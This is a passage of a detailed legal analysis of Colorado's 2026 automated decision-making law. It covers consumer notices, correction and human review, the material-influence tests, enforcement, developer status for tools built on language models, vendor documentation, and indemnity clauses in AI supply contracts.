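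The draft also required deployers to name each source of personal data, including the original source behind any data broker. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the October version kept this requirement and presumed that a deployer knows where its vendor got the data. The Chamber argued that the Act's reference to "categories" would be pointless if deployers had to name every source. This argument is weak because the Act's categories are categories of data, and the Act lists sources separately. The Chamber's objection to the presumption is stronger because the Act limits this duty to what the deployer can learn from the developer.

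A deployer may withhold trade secrets but must tell the consumer so. Lenders and schools can often use the notices that federal law already requires, if those notices contain what the Colorado Act requires.

### Correcting the data

When the nurse sees the mistake in the letter, she can ask for the personal data the company used and for correction of anything factually wrong or materially inaccurate. The Act does not require a deployer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so she can have the late payments removed from her record but has no right to have her score of 41 changed.

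Removing the payments helps her only if someone then makes the decision again. The August draft therefore defined reconsideration as repeating the decision-making process with the correct data and sending her the result. It gave the company 45 days to answer a correction request and required it to suspend the adverse outcome "where possible" in the meantime. That could mean keeping an apartment empty for six weeks. Most landlords would say this was not possible, and the draft did not explain how to test that claim.

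If the late payments had come from an outside database, the nurse might have had to contact its owner. The October draft required the deployer to send her, within fifteen days, a list of every third party holding the relevant data, with instructions for contacting each. The Chamber said that businesses could not trace their suppliers that quickly and asked for 45 days. It also opposed giving people their scores, arguing that applicants could use them to work out how a proprietary model operates. A single score of 41 reveals very little about a model, though a broker who collected thousands of scores might learn something.

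### Human review

The nurse can also ask for "meaningful human review" of the refusal. Under the Act's definition, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to conduct the review, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the program's output. A colleague of the leasing agent who glanced at the 41 and agreed with it would not meet this definition.

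However, the deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft made the deployer prove, with specific evidence, that a review would be unreasonable, so it could not refuse simply because review cost money. The draft listed seven factors, including the harm to the person, whether the harm is reversible, the cost of the review and the size of the deployer. If the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumed that review was reasonable unless the deployer showed that it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

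The draft uses housing as its example of a basic need. A property company declines to renew a low-income tenant's lease because of recorded violations, even though an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. The nurse's case is weaker because she lost a chance at one apartment, not her home, and the company could argue that she can rent elsewhere. The company would probably still lose on the ordinary factors, because comparing her date of birth with the former tenant's would take a few minutes.

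The reviewer's duties depend on what seems to have gone wrong. If the program lacked information, as in the nurse's case, the reviewer looks at the evidence. If the program seems to have malfunctioned, the reviewer may need to audit it. In another of the draft's examples, a customer asks for review after a shop's program denies her a store card. The reviewer confirms that the program worked and that her credit score was below the cut-off, and the review ends there, at little cost to the shop.

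An audit is harder for a company that licenses its software from a vendor. In the draft's example, a program marked a tenant with a perfect payment record as unlikely to pay, and the property company was expected either to audit the program or to meet a "particularly high burden" of showing why not. A small landlord can't audit a vendor's model without the vendor's help, and the Act requires the vendor only to supply instructions for review, not to take part in the review.

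The August draft also required, where feasible, that the reviewer be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate, and that the reviewer not use an automated tool to help. The deployer had ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 to complete the review and give specific reasons. The Chamber complained that even the October version was still more prescriptive than the Act.

### Records for three years

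For at least three years after the decision, in the nurse's case until at least 4 March 2030, the property manager must keep the records it reasonably needs to show that it complied. The Act's examples include version identifiers, change logs and documentation of mitigation. For each human review, the August draft added the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the evidence available, the times, and a written justification of the result.

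These records protect a deployer that follows the rules, but a claimant's lawyer would also ask for them in a discrimination suit. If they showed that the company's reviewers overrode low scores for men but seldom for women, the company would find the difference hard to explain.

### When a score "materially influences" a decision

These duties apply only if the program materially influenced the decision, which excludes output that was only a trivial, or "de minimis", factor. A program that rejects applicants by itself clearly meets this test, while one that only translates an application for a human reader does not. The dispute is over the most common arrangement, in which a person sees the program's score and then decides.

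The Act allows the attorney general to clarify the phrase with presumptions and examples. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible tests and asked the public to choose between them. Under the *trivial-factor test*, the Act would cover any output whose effect on the outcome was more than trivial or incidental, even if other factors mattered more. The *substantial-factor test* would cover an output only if it was a substantial factor, so a deployer could avoid coverage by showing that other information played a significantly larger role.

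Under both tests, a score is presumed to be a material influence if it is about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, and it is consistent with the outcome. The nurse's score of 41 meets all three conditions, so the property manager would have to rebut the presumption. The tests differ in what evidence would rebut it.

| What the leasing agent did | Trivial-factor test | Substantial-factor test |
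|---|---|---|
| Recorded a refusal based on income and references before seeing the score | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Saw the score, then checked income and references, which also pointed to refusal | Probably covered, unless she can show that her judgement was independent | Probably not covered, if she had the authority and knowledge to decide for herself |
| Saw the score and refused without checking anything else | Covered | Covered |

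The middle row describes many real decisions. Fisher Phillips predicted in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the choice of test would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

The trivial-factor test fits the ordinary meaning of "de minimis" better. A factor can matter without being substantial, so a court might find that the substantial-factor test rewrites the statute. But the Act separately excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses", which would be nearly redundant if "de minimis" already meant trivial. The substantial-factor test also brings Colorado closer to California, where a tool falls outside the rules if a person understands its output, analyses the other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

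Business groups wanted Colorado's threshold aligned with California's. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) complained that Colorado's was far lower, since California's rules cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. It asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act when a person keeps full authority over the decision.

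The October draft adopted the substantial-factor test, which the Chamber approved of, but kept the presumption. The Chamber objected that the rule "penalizes accuracy", because an experienced reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the program for her own reasons would fall under the presumption simply for agreeing with it. Agreement doesn't prove influence, but the reviewer's own reasons are the evidence that rebuts the presumption, and only the deployer has them. The nurse can't know what the leasing agent thought before the agent saw the 41. The main burden on businesses is having to write the reasons down.

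Consumer groups had the opposite worry. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the rules a positive step, but joined two other groups in warning that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. The substantial-factor test is a likely example. A company could have a qualified employee review every score, give her the applicant's file and the power to disagree, and then claim that the file decided each case, even if she disagreed only once a year.

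The adopted rule keeps a presumption, which Staney quotes as covering a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person that is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". Earlier versions referred to review by the decision-maker, so the new wording could reach a score seen only by an assistant who works for the deployer. Staney writes that to rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence of what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time she had and whether she could disagree. Deployers should also check whether the adopted text still requires the score to be consistent with the outcome, since the Chamber objected mainly to that condition.

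A deployer that rebuts the presumption may make it harder to shift part of the fault to its vendor later. The section on dividing fault in discrimination cases also applies only where a covered ADMT materially influenced the decision. If the property manager tells the attorney general that the score hardly mattered, and rejected applicants then sue for discrimination, the manager will find it awkward to argue that the vendor should share the fault because the score was decisive.

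### A short timetable and a promise of restraint

The attorney general's deadline for the rules was the day the duties begin, so a rush was likely from the start. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office took informal comments until 13 July and planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September. That draft came out on 6 October, less than three weeks before the public hearing on 26 October. His office adopted the rules on 19 November, leaving businesses six weeks to prepare.

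Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups pressed the attorney general at the hearing about the tight timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after publication, a grace period before enforcement, or staged dates. He probably could not have granted the first request in full, because the Act itself sets the starting date for the notices and reviews.

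Instead, the attorney general's office said in a letter accompanying the October draft that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and use appropriate discretion while businesses came into compliance. The Chamber replied that the statement was not binding and did not define an egregious violation, and asked him to put the policy into the rules.

The Chamber was right that the promise has little legal force, and it also may not outlast the attorney general whose office made it. Phil Weiser's second term ends in January 2027, within weeks of the duties taking effect. His successor, elected in November 2026, will decide which cases to bring and can drop the policy without changing any rule.

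### Enforcement, penalties and the right to cure

If the nurse never receives the letter, she can complain to the attorney general but can't sue over it herself. The attorney general can also act against the program's developer if it fails to give the property manager the required documentation.

The 2026 Act makes a violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act instead of setting its own fine. The 2024 Act was part of the same statute, and the Colorado Sun gave its maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation, so that figure probably carries over. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If each person who should have received a letter is a separate violation, a property manager that rejected 200 applicants and wrote to none of them would face a maximum of $4 million. A court would be unlikely to impose anything close to that on a first offender,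 but the maximum gives the attorney general a strong position in settlement talks.

Most deployers will get a chance to fix a violation before the attorney general sues. If he thinks the violation can be cured, he must send a notice and wait 60 days, which the legislature reduced from 90 in the March draft. A deployer could easily send 200 late letters in that time. But the attorney general decides whether a cure is possible, and he could reasonably conclude that a late letter does not cure the harm to an applicant who lost an apartment because nobody told her about an error in time.

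The attorney general can also skip the cure period if he can show that the business violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. The Act defines neither word. If a property manager sends the same defective letter to 200 people, that could count as one mistake in a template or as 200 violations. If it counts as 200, the manager might already be a repeat offender. The Chamber asked for a rule limiting "knowing" and "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected failures.

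The subsection on curing violations expires on 1 January 2030, after which the attorney general can sue without warning. The same subsection requires him to report to the legislature each January, starting in 2028, on the cases he has filed against developers and deployers and the cure periods he has offered. That requirement also expires in 2030, so the public will lose its yearly count of enforcement at the same time as enforcement becomes easier.

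How often the attorney general sues will depend partly on staff. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, on the assumption that the work would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law covers every non-exempt employer, landlord, lender and school in Colorado that uses a covered tool. The appropriation covers only that fiscal year, and the duties begin halfway through it. The office can also assign its existing consumer protection lawyers to cases it cares about. Even so, a deployer is more likely to hear from the attorney general because of a run of complaints than because of a routine inspection.

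### The xAI lawsuit and federal pressure

In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 Act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement of the 2026 Act was suspended as a result. Deployers should not rely on this report, because xAI sued before the 2026 Act existed, and in October that Act had no duties in force to suspend.

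The conduct of the people closest to the law also suggests that no court had given companies a grace period. The attorney general's office held its hearing and adopted rules that start on 1 January 2027. The Chamber asked for a grace period in its October comments. On 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still described 1 January as the date compliance begins in Colorado.

A suspension would make more sense for the 2024 Act. Its duties were due to begin on 30 June 2026, and its repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027. On a literal reading of the 2026 Act's timing clause, the 2024 Act applied for the six months in between, although most accounts treat it as never having taken effect. The Department of Law also cited a section of the 2024 Act as authority for the new rules. An order or agreement not to enforce the old duties would cover those six months. The practical risk is small, since only the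 attorney general could have enforced those duties.

In his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, President Trump criticised the 2024 Act's ban on algorithmic discrimination and told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. The 2026 Act no longer contains the duty he criticised. A new challenge would have to target the notices and explanations, perhaps by arguing that the state is compelling businesses to speak. Deployers must still provide these notices and explanations until a court accepts such an argument.

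## When a general-purpose AI model ends up in a decision tool

The furniture chain and the property manager each licensed a finished program from one vendor. Vendors now build many such programs on a language model that another company trained. The same model can draft emails, translate a lease or score a job application, and the company that trained it may never learn which of these its customers use it for.

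Suppose an AI laboratory licenses its language model to a software firm in Boulder. The firm builds a product that reads applicants' essays and school records and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A private college in Colorado Springs buys the product, enters its own admission criteria, sets a cut-off of 70 and rejects nearly everyone below it. The college is a deployer. If the laboratory or the firm is a developer, it may have to give the college documents and bear part of the fault if the scores are discriminatory.

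### Who counts as a developer

In the 2026 Act, the Colorado General Assembly made a business operating in the state a developer if it does any of the following:

- develops, sells, licenses or otherwise makes commercially available a covered ADMT
- develops a component designed, marketed, intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted for use in a covered ADMT
- intentionally and substantially modifies an ADMT so that it becomes a covered ADMT

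The Boulder firm is a developer because it sells a scoring product that the college uses for admissions. The laboratory's position depends on how it provides its model. If it published a guide to building admissions software, or signed a contract describing the firm's product, its model is a component meant for a covered ADMT. If it offers the model to anyone who pays and never mentions admissions, it has a good argument that the model is not such a component.

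The laboratory is also exempt if the firm put the model into a covered ADMT without the laboratory's "actual knowledge", even if the laboratory could have guessed. This protects a company with thousands of customers it has never spoken to, but gives it a reason not to ask them what they are building.

The Act does not say whose knowledge counts. If a support engineer at the laboratory once helped the firm fix its scoring instructions, the college's lawyers would argue that the laboratory knew. The Act also does not say what happens if the laboratory finds out a year later. The wording suggests that knowledge is judged at the time of integration, so the laboratory could argue that it remains excluded.

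A research group that builds a scoring model to study bias, and doesn't use it to make decisions about anyone, is not a developer either. The legislature added this exclusion to the March draft.

### A tool becomes covered through its use

A tool is a covered ADMT only if it "is used" to materially influence a consequential decision, so its status depends on its use, not its design. On a literal reading, the firm's product becomes a covered ADMT when the college first relies on a score to admit or reject somebody, not when the firm finishes it or the college pays for it.

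This is odd, because a company can become a developer through something its customer does. A tool can also easily qualify as an ADMT, since, as Zweifel-Keegan stresses, its output need only "make, guide or assist" a decision. If the college gave applicants' files directly to the laboratory's model and asked for a ranking, the model itself could become a covered ADMT, and the laboratory would be licensing a covered ADMT without having changed anything.

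The Act addresses this mainly by limiting developers' obligations. A developer has to supply documents only for a tool that somebody marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed to influence consequential decisions, and the fault section excuses it from liability for unintended uses. The laboratory could therefore count as a developer but have no documents to supply and no liability.

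These two limits differ slightly. The fault section depends on what *the developer* intended, marketed or configured, while the documentation section does not specify whose marketing counts. If the Boulder firm advertised the laboratory's model for admissions, the laboratory might owe documents for a use it never promoted. The laboratory would argue that it can't control its customers' advertising, and a court might well agree.

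The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's March draft would have required a developer to keep records if it created a system with a "reasonable expectation" that somebody might use it for consequential decisions. Any developer selling a capable language model can reasonably expect that. The legislature dropped the phrase, and under the Act, a developer that learns its system is being used for such decisions has no documentation duty unless the use is also consistent with the "intended and contracted uses".

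### When the customer changes the tool

An "intentional and substantial modification" is a deliberate change that materially alters a tool's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use, however small or large the technical change. The Boulder firm could replace the entire language model without making a substantial modification, provided the product still scored applicants for admission. The college could make a substantial modification by rewriting one sentence of instructions, if that materially changed the tool's use.

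Suppose the firm had instead sold the college a product that marks practice essays to help students improve their writing, and the college rewrote the instructions so that the product ranks applicants. Turning an ordinary ADMT into a covered one would normally make the college a developer. But the college is probably only a deployer, because the Act excludes a business that develops and uses an ADMT "for internal purposes" and does not make it available to others for consequential decisions. That second condition would make little sense unless a business's own decisions counted as internal, although an applicant might object that rejecting outsiders is not an internal purpose.

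But if the college licenses its altered version to two other colleges, it becomes a developer and must document the tool for them as any vendor would. Sharing it with an affiliate would probably still count as internal use.

The college's change matters more to the Boulder firm. The Act excludes a "preceding developer" when an unaffiliated business modifies its tool in a way that changes the tool's use. The firm that sold an essay-marking product is therefore not the developer of the college's admissions ranker. Read literally, the exclusion would end the firm's developer status for *all* its customers once one of them modified the tool, but a court would surely confine it to the modified version.

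The same exclusion has a less obvious problem. It applies if the modification changes the tool's intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured *or* contracted use. A similar list in the fault section works against vendors, but this one can help them. Suppose the firm advertises its product for admissions and scholarships but delivers it set up only for admissions, and the college then sets it up for scholarships. The firm can argue that it is no longer the developer because the college changed the configured use. The college can reply that the firm advertised that use. The college should win, since otherwise a vendor could avoid developer status by leaving the last step of the set-up to its customers, but the text does not settle the question.

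Language models make such disputes more likely because a customer that once needed programmers to repurpose a scoring program may now need only to type a paragraph. The firm might call that paragraph a modification, while the college would say it used the text box as the firm intended. If the manual invites customers to enter "any criteria you like", the college has the better argument.

### Tools that a business builds for itself

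If the college had its own staff build the scoring program, it would still be a deployer, because that definition does not depend on who made the tool, but it would not be a developer. It would owe the same notices, explanations and reviews, and would have to work out for itself how to explain a score.

The college would also have no vendor to share fault with, because no other company developed the program. Amazon would have been in this position with its recruiting tool. If the college's staff built the program on the laboratory's model, the college could try to bring the laboratory into the case. That would fail if the laboratory had forbidden such uses and had not encouraged or helped with this one.

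If the college paid an outside contractor to build the same program, the contractor would be a developer, because it developed a covered ADMT for someone else. The contractor may cost more than the college's own programmers, but it could be a co-defendant if the college were sued.

| What happens | Laboratory | Boulder firm | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm sells an admissions scorer, and its contract with the laboratory describes the product | Developer | Developer | Deployer |
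| The firm builds the same product without the laboratory's knowledge | Not a developer | Developer | Deployer |
| The college turns an essay-marking product into an admissions ranker for its own use | Probably not a developer | Not a developer, unless it promoted or set up that use | Deployer |
| The college does the same and licenses the result to other colleges | Probably not a developer | Not a developer, unless it promoted or set up that use | Deployer and developer |
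| The college's staff build a scorer on the model, against the laboratory's terms | Probably not liable, whatever its status | Not involved | Deployer, with nobody to share the fault |

### Chatbots and acceptable-use policies

Most laboratories also offer their models to the public as chatbots. The Act excludes technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to give them information, make recommendations or generate other content, if it meets two conditions. It must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision. It must also be subject to an acceptable-use policy that prohibits using its output in such a decision.

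The exclusion does not apply to the Boulder firm, because it sells its product for admissions. A policy that permits consequential uses as long as a person reviews the output does not qualify either, because the Act requires the policy to prohibit them.

Suppose an admissions officer breaches the laboratory's policy by pasting forty essays into its public chatbot and asking for a ranking. If only the laboratory's intentions count, the chatbot is not an ADMT. The college has avoided the Act by breaking the laboratory's rules, and owes the rejected applicants no notice, explanation or review. If the college's intentions count too, the chatbot is an ADMT and the college has to comply. But the exclusion then has little effect, because a chatbot that nobody uses for consequential decisions creates no duties anyway.

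The March draft did not specify whose intentions mattered. The legislature added the words "by a person", which naturally include the college, so the better reading is probably that the college's intentions count. This reading adds little to the laboratory's legal burden, since a laboratory that neither promoted nor intended the ranking still owes no documents and no damages under the fault section. It also keeps the college's duties to applicants in place.

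The Act does not require a laboratory to enforce its policy. A laboratory could forbid the use of its model for admissions decisions, see from its own records that dozens of colleges were using it that way, and keep billing them. A claimant would argue that a company that knowingly profits from a use intends it. A court could accept that argument, but the claimant would first have to find the records.

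### What a developer must document

Section 6-1-1702 requires a developer to make the following available to each deployer of its covered ADMT, in a form the deployer can reasonably understand:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used to train it, including personal data, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks, and the circumstances in which nobody should use it
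- instructions for using and monitoring it and, where applicable, for human review
- the information the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices and explanations

The list is shorter than the 2024 Act's and does not require the developer to test for discrimination. A developer must disclose the limitations it knows about, so a firm that never compares scores for men and women has less to disclose than one that does. Failing to make that comparison may increase the firm's share of the fault in a lawsuit, but it does not breach this section.

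The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) summarises the duty as applying when somebody markets or advertises a tool to influence consequential decisions. That summary is fair but too short for a vendor to rely on, because configuring, contracting, selling or licensing a tool for such decisions also triggers the duty. A firm that doesn't advertise can still owe documents if its engineers configure a tool for one customer to use in these decisions.

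Before drafting his rules, the attorney general asked for views on how to divide responsibilities when deployers rely on vendors' tools, and on whether to specify what developers must disclose about limitations, according to the law firm Ogletree. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft did specify this, by requiring the statement of intended uses to name the types of consequential decision for which the tool is and is not suitable. Under that draft, the Boulder firm would have to say whether it meant its product for admissions, scholarships or expulsions, not just that the product "supports enrolment teams".

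The training-data description would have to be detailed enough for the college to understand it and reveal whether the data included sensitive or biometric data. The draft used weaker language for the instructions, which "should" cover the data the tool needs, how to monitor it, and how to find the main factors behind a particular score. Finding those factors is hard when the product is built on a language model, because the model's explanation of why an applicant scored 64 may be fluent but not match how it arrived at the number.

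### Withholding trade secrets

The March draft included a sentence saying that a developer need not disclose a trade secret. The legislature removed it from the developer's section but kept an equivalent one for deployers. A developer must now provide its documents in a form that "protects trade secrets" and tell the deployer if it withholds information the deployer needs for its notices.

The August draft built on this change. A developer would have to cite its legal authority for withholding anything and still provide enough information to satisfy the section without revealing the secret. For example, the laboratory could keep its list of training documents private but would have to describe the categories. This is a reasonable reading of the Act for training data. It works less well if the secret is information the deployer needs, such as the weight a scoring formula gives to each school.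 A vendor might then have to choose between exposing the formula and selling a tool that its customers can't lawfully explain.

### Updates and records

A developer must notify deployers within "a reasonable time" of material updates, substantial modifications, and changes to a tool's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. An update is material if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to materially affect the tool's relevant outputs or stated intended use. Routine maintenance and bug fixes do not count if they have no such effect.

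Suppose the laboratory replaces its model in February, halfway through the admissions season, and the Boulder firm's product begins scoring the same essays lower. An applicant who would have received 72 in January now gets 66 and falls below the college's cut-off. The firm didn't write the new model, but it should know that a new one may change the scores, so it can't avoid the duty by not testing. The Act does not require notice *before* the update. A careful college would ask for advance notice in its contract, or ask the firm to keep the old version running until the season ends.

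The legislature added an easier way to give notice. A developer may publish release notes if it also tells each deployer directly that it has done so, for example by emailing a link.

Developers must keep these documents, notices and version records for at least three years after creating them, whereas a deployer's three-year period starts with each decision. Suppose the firm writes its manual in January 2027 and the college uses the product until December 2029. The firm may discard the manual in January 2030, but the college must keep its records of the last decisions until December 2032. The college should save its own copy of the manual, which may be its best evidence that the firm intended the product for admissions.

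### The rule on midstream developers

A developer must give its documents to deployers, which works poorly when the two have never dealt with each other. The laboratory may not know that the college exists. The Boulder firm knows both, but it only has to describe the training data "to the extent known", and it may know very little about how the laboratory trained the model.

The August draft called a company in the firm's position a "midstream developer", meaning one that builds another company's covered ADMT into its own and supplies the result to others. A midstream developer would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the documents of every developer whose covered ADMT it used as a component, and pass them on to its customers. The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other companies' language models and sells it to customers who add their own data.

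The law firm blog Byte Back (2026) described the draft as "extending obligations to midstream developers". But the Act already made the Boulder firm a developer. The draft added a duty to collect and forward documents written by others. The Boulder firm could object that the attorney general may only "implement and clarify" the Act, which mentions no such duty. He could reply that without the duty, the college would often receive a manual with no information about the model that produces the scores.

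The August text also has drafting problems. It cites section 6-1-1704 for developers' documents, but that section covers deployers' notices, and developers' documents come under 6-1-1702. It seems to apply only where the customer "further configures" the tool before using it, although a college that changed nothing would need the documents just as much. It gives the firm no right to demand anything from the laboratory. If the laboratory owes no documents because nobody promoted its model for consequential decisions, the firm can ask for documents, receive none and pass none on. Vendors should check the rules adopted on 19 November for changes on these points.

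Business groups addressed the same problem from the customer's side. In Crenshaw's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to tracing vendors' sources and asked the attorney general to require each deployer to name only the source that supplied its data directly. The midstream rule would partly meet that objection by moving information down the chain, but it covers developers' documents and not every data broker's records. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), whose members work at every stage of the chain, asked for clear liability structures for both developers and deployers. It also wanted Colorado to treat companies as compliant if they already followed substantially equivalent rules elsewhere. That would suit a laboratory selling one model in fifty states, but the college would still need the specific information Colorado requires in its letters to applicants.

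### Narrow manuals and broad sales pitches

A vendor's description of its product affects both its duties and its liability. If the Boulder firm writes that its product is for admissions, it must document the product and may share the fault when admissions scores discriminate. If it writes that the product is only for marking practice essays, and acts accordingly, it avoids both the duty and the liability. Vendors therefore have a reason to list few intended uses and many forbidden ones.

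This is often good for everyone. A firm that has tested its product only on admissions essays ought to warn colleges against using it for expulsions, and a college that ignores the warning deserves most of the blame. Customers also limit how much a vendor can restrict the use of its product. A college that wants to rank applicants is unlikely to buy a product whose manual forbids it, particularly once its lawyers explain that the college would bear the whole loss.

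A vendor could abuse these rules by forbidding a use in its manual and selling the product for that use anyway. It would still be liable, like the software company that advertised beyond its warehouse licence, but someone would have to prove what it promised. The manual is a permanent document written with the vendor's lawyers, while the sales pitch may have been a video call. A rejected applicant was not on that call, and the college may not have recorded it.

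Vague descriptions are harder to deal with than false ones. A firm might promise "deeper insight into every applicant" and never mention scores or decisions. The August draft would have required the firm to name the decisions it had in mind, but only if it already had a duty to document its product. The firm would say it had no such duty because it never sold the product for decisions. The attorney general could answer that a product that scores each applicant out of 100 has few uses besides making decisions, and that the firm configured it to produce those scores.

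A buyer can prevent much of this by asking the vendor, before signing, for a written list of the decisions it sells the tool for. The buyer should keep the answer with the slides, the emails and any requests it made to the vendor's engineers. If the vendor refuses to list the decision the buyer has in mind, the buyer should expect to bear the fault alone.

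## A vendor contract with an indemnity clause

Even if a buyer gets its vendor to list the intended uses in writing, it still has to read the rest of the contract, because other terms determine which company pays when someone sues. Subsection (7) of the fault section overrides some of those terms in discrimination cases.

In the earlier example, six women won $300,000 over the hiring program. The furniture chain's share was 60% ($180,000) and the software company's was 40% ($120,000). Suppose the chain pays $50,000 a year for its licence.

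### What AI supply contracts usually say

An indemnity often comes with a promise to *defend*, which means paying the other company's lawyers from the day someone sues. A *liability cap* limits what one company can recover from the other, often to a year's fees. A *warranty* is a promise about the product, for example that it works as the manual describes. A *disclaimer* withdraws promises that the law would otherwise imply.

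Shelkey (2026) writes in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* that most AI contracts resemble ordinary software subscriptions. The vendor caps its liability and disclaims any warranty of accuracy, and the customer is responsible for how it uses the tool. Shelkey thinks this made sense when a person made all the consequential decisions. Sophisticated buyers now ask for accuracy thresholds, audit rights and liability tied to results, and vendors resist some of these demands.

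Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, gives figures from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts:

| Term | AI vendors' contracts | Software subscriptions generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

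AI vendors cap their liability only slightly more often than other software companies, but they promise much less about the product. The third row matters most in Colorado, where a vendor's documentation helps determine its liability. Mack also found that 33% of AI vendors indemnify customers against intellectual property claims by third parties. The figures don't include how many contracts make the customer indemnify the vendor for discrimination, so we can't use them to work out how many clauses the ban will void.

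### A customer that covers its vendor

Suppose the chain's licence contains this term:

> Customer will indemnify, defend and hold harmless Vendor against all claims arising from Customer's use of the Program.

Without subsection (7), the software company could pay the women its $120,000 and then recover the money from the chain, so the chain would end up paying however the jury divided the fault. Both versions of the subsection void the indemnity clause to the extent that it protects the software company from damages for its own discriminatory conduct. The ban covers any contract between a developer and a deployer, so the companies can't avoid it with a side letter.

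The ban may not apply to a contract between two developers, such as an AI laboratory's standard terms that make a software firm cover the laboratory's losses. Because that contract is not between a developer and a deployer, the ban would apply only if a court considered it a contract "for the use of" the technology in making consequential decisions.

The chain's promise also covers claims other than discrimination. If its managers uploaded personal data they had no right to share, and the people concerned sued the software company, the chain would have to pay. The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's March draft voids a clause only "to that extent", so this part of the promise would survive. The 2026 Act omits those words and makes "the provision" void. On a strict reading, the software company would lose the whole promise, including its cover for data claims.

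A court could avoid that result by treating each kind of claim as a separate provision, or by applying the severability clause found in most contracts, which preserves the lawful parts of an unlawful term. The Act also provides that the subsection does not otherwise limit the enforceability of commercial terms. But the strict reading is plausible enough that a vendor should put discrimination claims in a separate numbered clause, so that if a court adopts that reading, the vendor loses only that clause.

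### A vendor that covers its customer

Now suppose the promise runs the other way:

> Vendor will indemnify, defend and hold harmless Customer against discrimination claims to the extent caused by a fault in the Program.

The March draft voids protection for the protected company's "own acts or omissions". Here the chain is the protected company and the software company is at fault, so the draft does not void the promise. The 2026 Act's wording is "the developer's or deployer's own acts or omissions". Read literally, that would void the promise, because it protects the chain from liability for the acts of the software company, which is the developer.

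The literal reading is probably wrong. It would stop a vendor from paying for its own mistakes, which is the opposite of the ban's purpose, and it would make the word "own" almost redundant. Finnegan, a law firm, reads the Act as voiding only terms that protect a party from liability for its own conduct, and Marmor and colleagues describe it the same way. Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* describes the ban more broadly, as voiding indemnities that shift liability for violations of Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. A short summary in a client alert is weak evidence for either reading.

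Even if the promise survives, it gives the chain limited help with damages. If each company owes only its own share, the chain's $180,000 is for its own fault, and the software company can't lawfully cover it. The promise helps mainly if a court makes the chain pay the full $300,000 and the chain wants $120,000 back. Colorado's statute on repayment between wrongdoers may entitle the chain to that money anyway.

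The vendor's indemnity promise could be worth more in a case of unintended bias, where the employer typically owes back pay and nobody owes damages. The ban refers only to "liability for damages", so a promise to reimburse back pay may be valid. A court might still refuse to enforce it as contrary to the same public policy.

### A cap on the vendor's liability

The third sample clause is the most common:

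> Vendor's total liability under this agreement will not exceed the fees Customer paid in the previous twelve months.

The cap doesn't affect the women because they never signed the contract, so they can collect the software company's $120,000 share from the company. The cap matters if the chain has paid the full $300,000 and asks the software company for that share. The software company would offer $50,000, leaving the chain to bear the other $70,000.

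The chain would argue that the cap is void because it "has the effect of" holding the software company harmless for that $70,000. The software company would reply that a cap is an ordinary commercial term and that Colorado's legislature names caps when it means to ban them. *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-106-109*, which covers contracts signed by the state, voids indemnities given by the state and separately voids certain limits on other parties' liability. Subsection (7) does not separately mention limits on liability.

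Neither side clearly has the stronger argument. The chain could also argue that its claim for repayment arises under a statute rather than "under this agreement", so the cap never applied. The cap still applies to ordinary complaints, such as a program that crashes during the busiest hiring week.

### Paying the lawyers before anyone decides fault

A promise to defend takes effect long before a verdict. For example, the software company might spend $80,000 on lawyers and demand under the first sample clause that the chain pay the legal bills each month.

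Both versions of the ban expressly include promises to "defend". But they apply to liability for a company's own acts in violation of anti-discrimination law, and nobody yet knows whether there was a violation. If the jury clears the software company, the company has no such liability, and the chain probably owes the $80,000. If the jury finds the software company 40% at fault, the ban presumably lets the chain refuse to pay for defending that share, or recover what it has already paid. The text does not settle who pays before the verdict.

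Settlements make this harder because companies usually settle without admitting fault. If the software company settles with the women for $100,000 and asks the chain to reimburse it, a court might have to decide who was at fault to determine whether the indemnity is valid. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advises businesses to review broad mutual indemnities, exceptions to liability caps, and terms on who controls the defence and settlement of claims. The simplest arrangement is for each company to pay its own lawyers and for the contract to say how they will reimburse each other afterwards. A fixed split agreed in advance would not be safe, since it could make one company pay for the other's fault.

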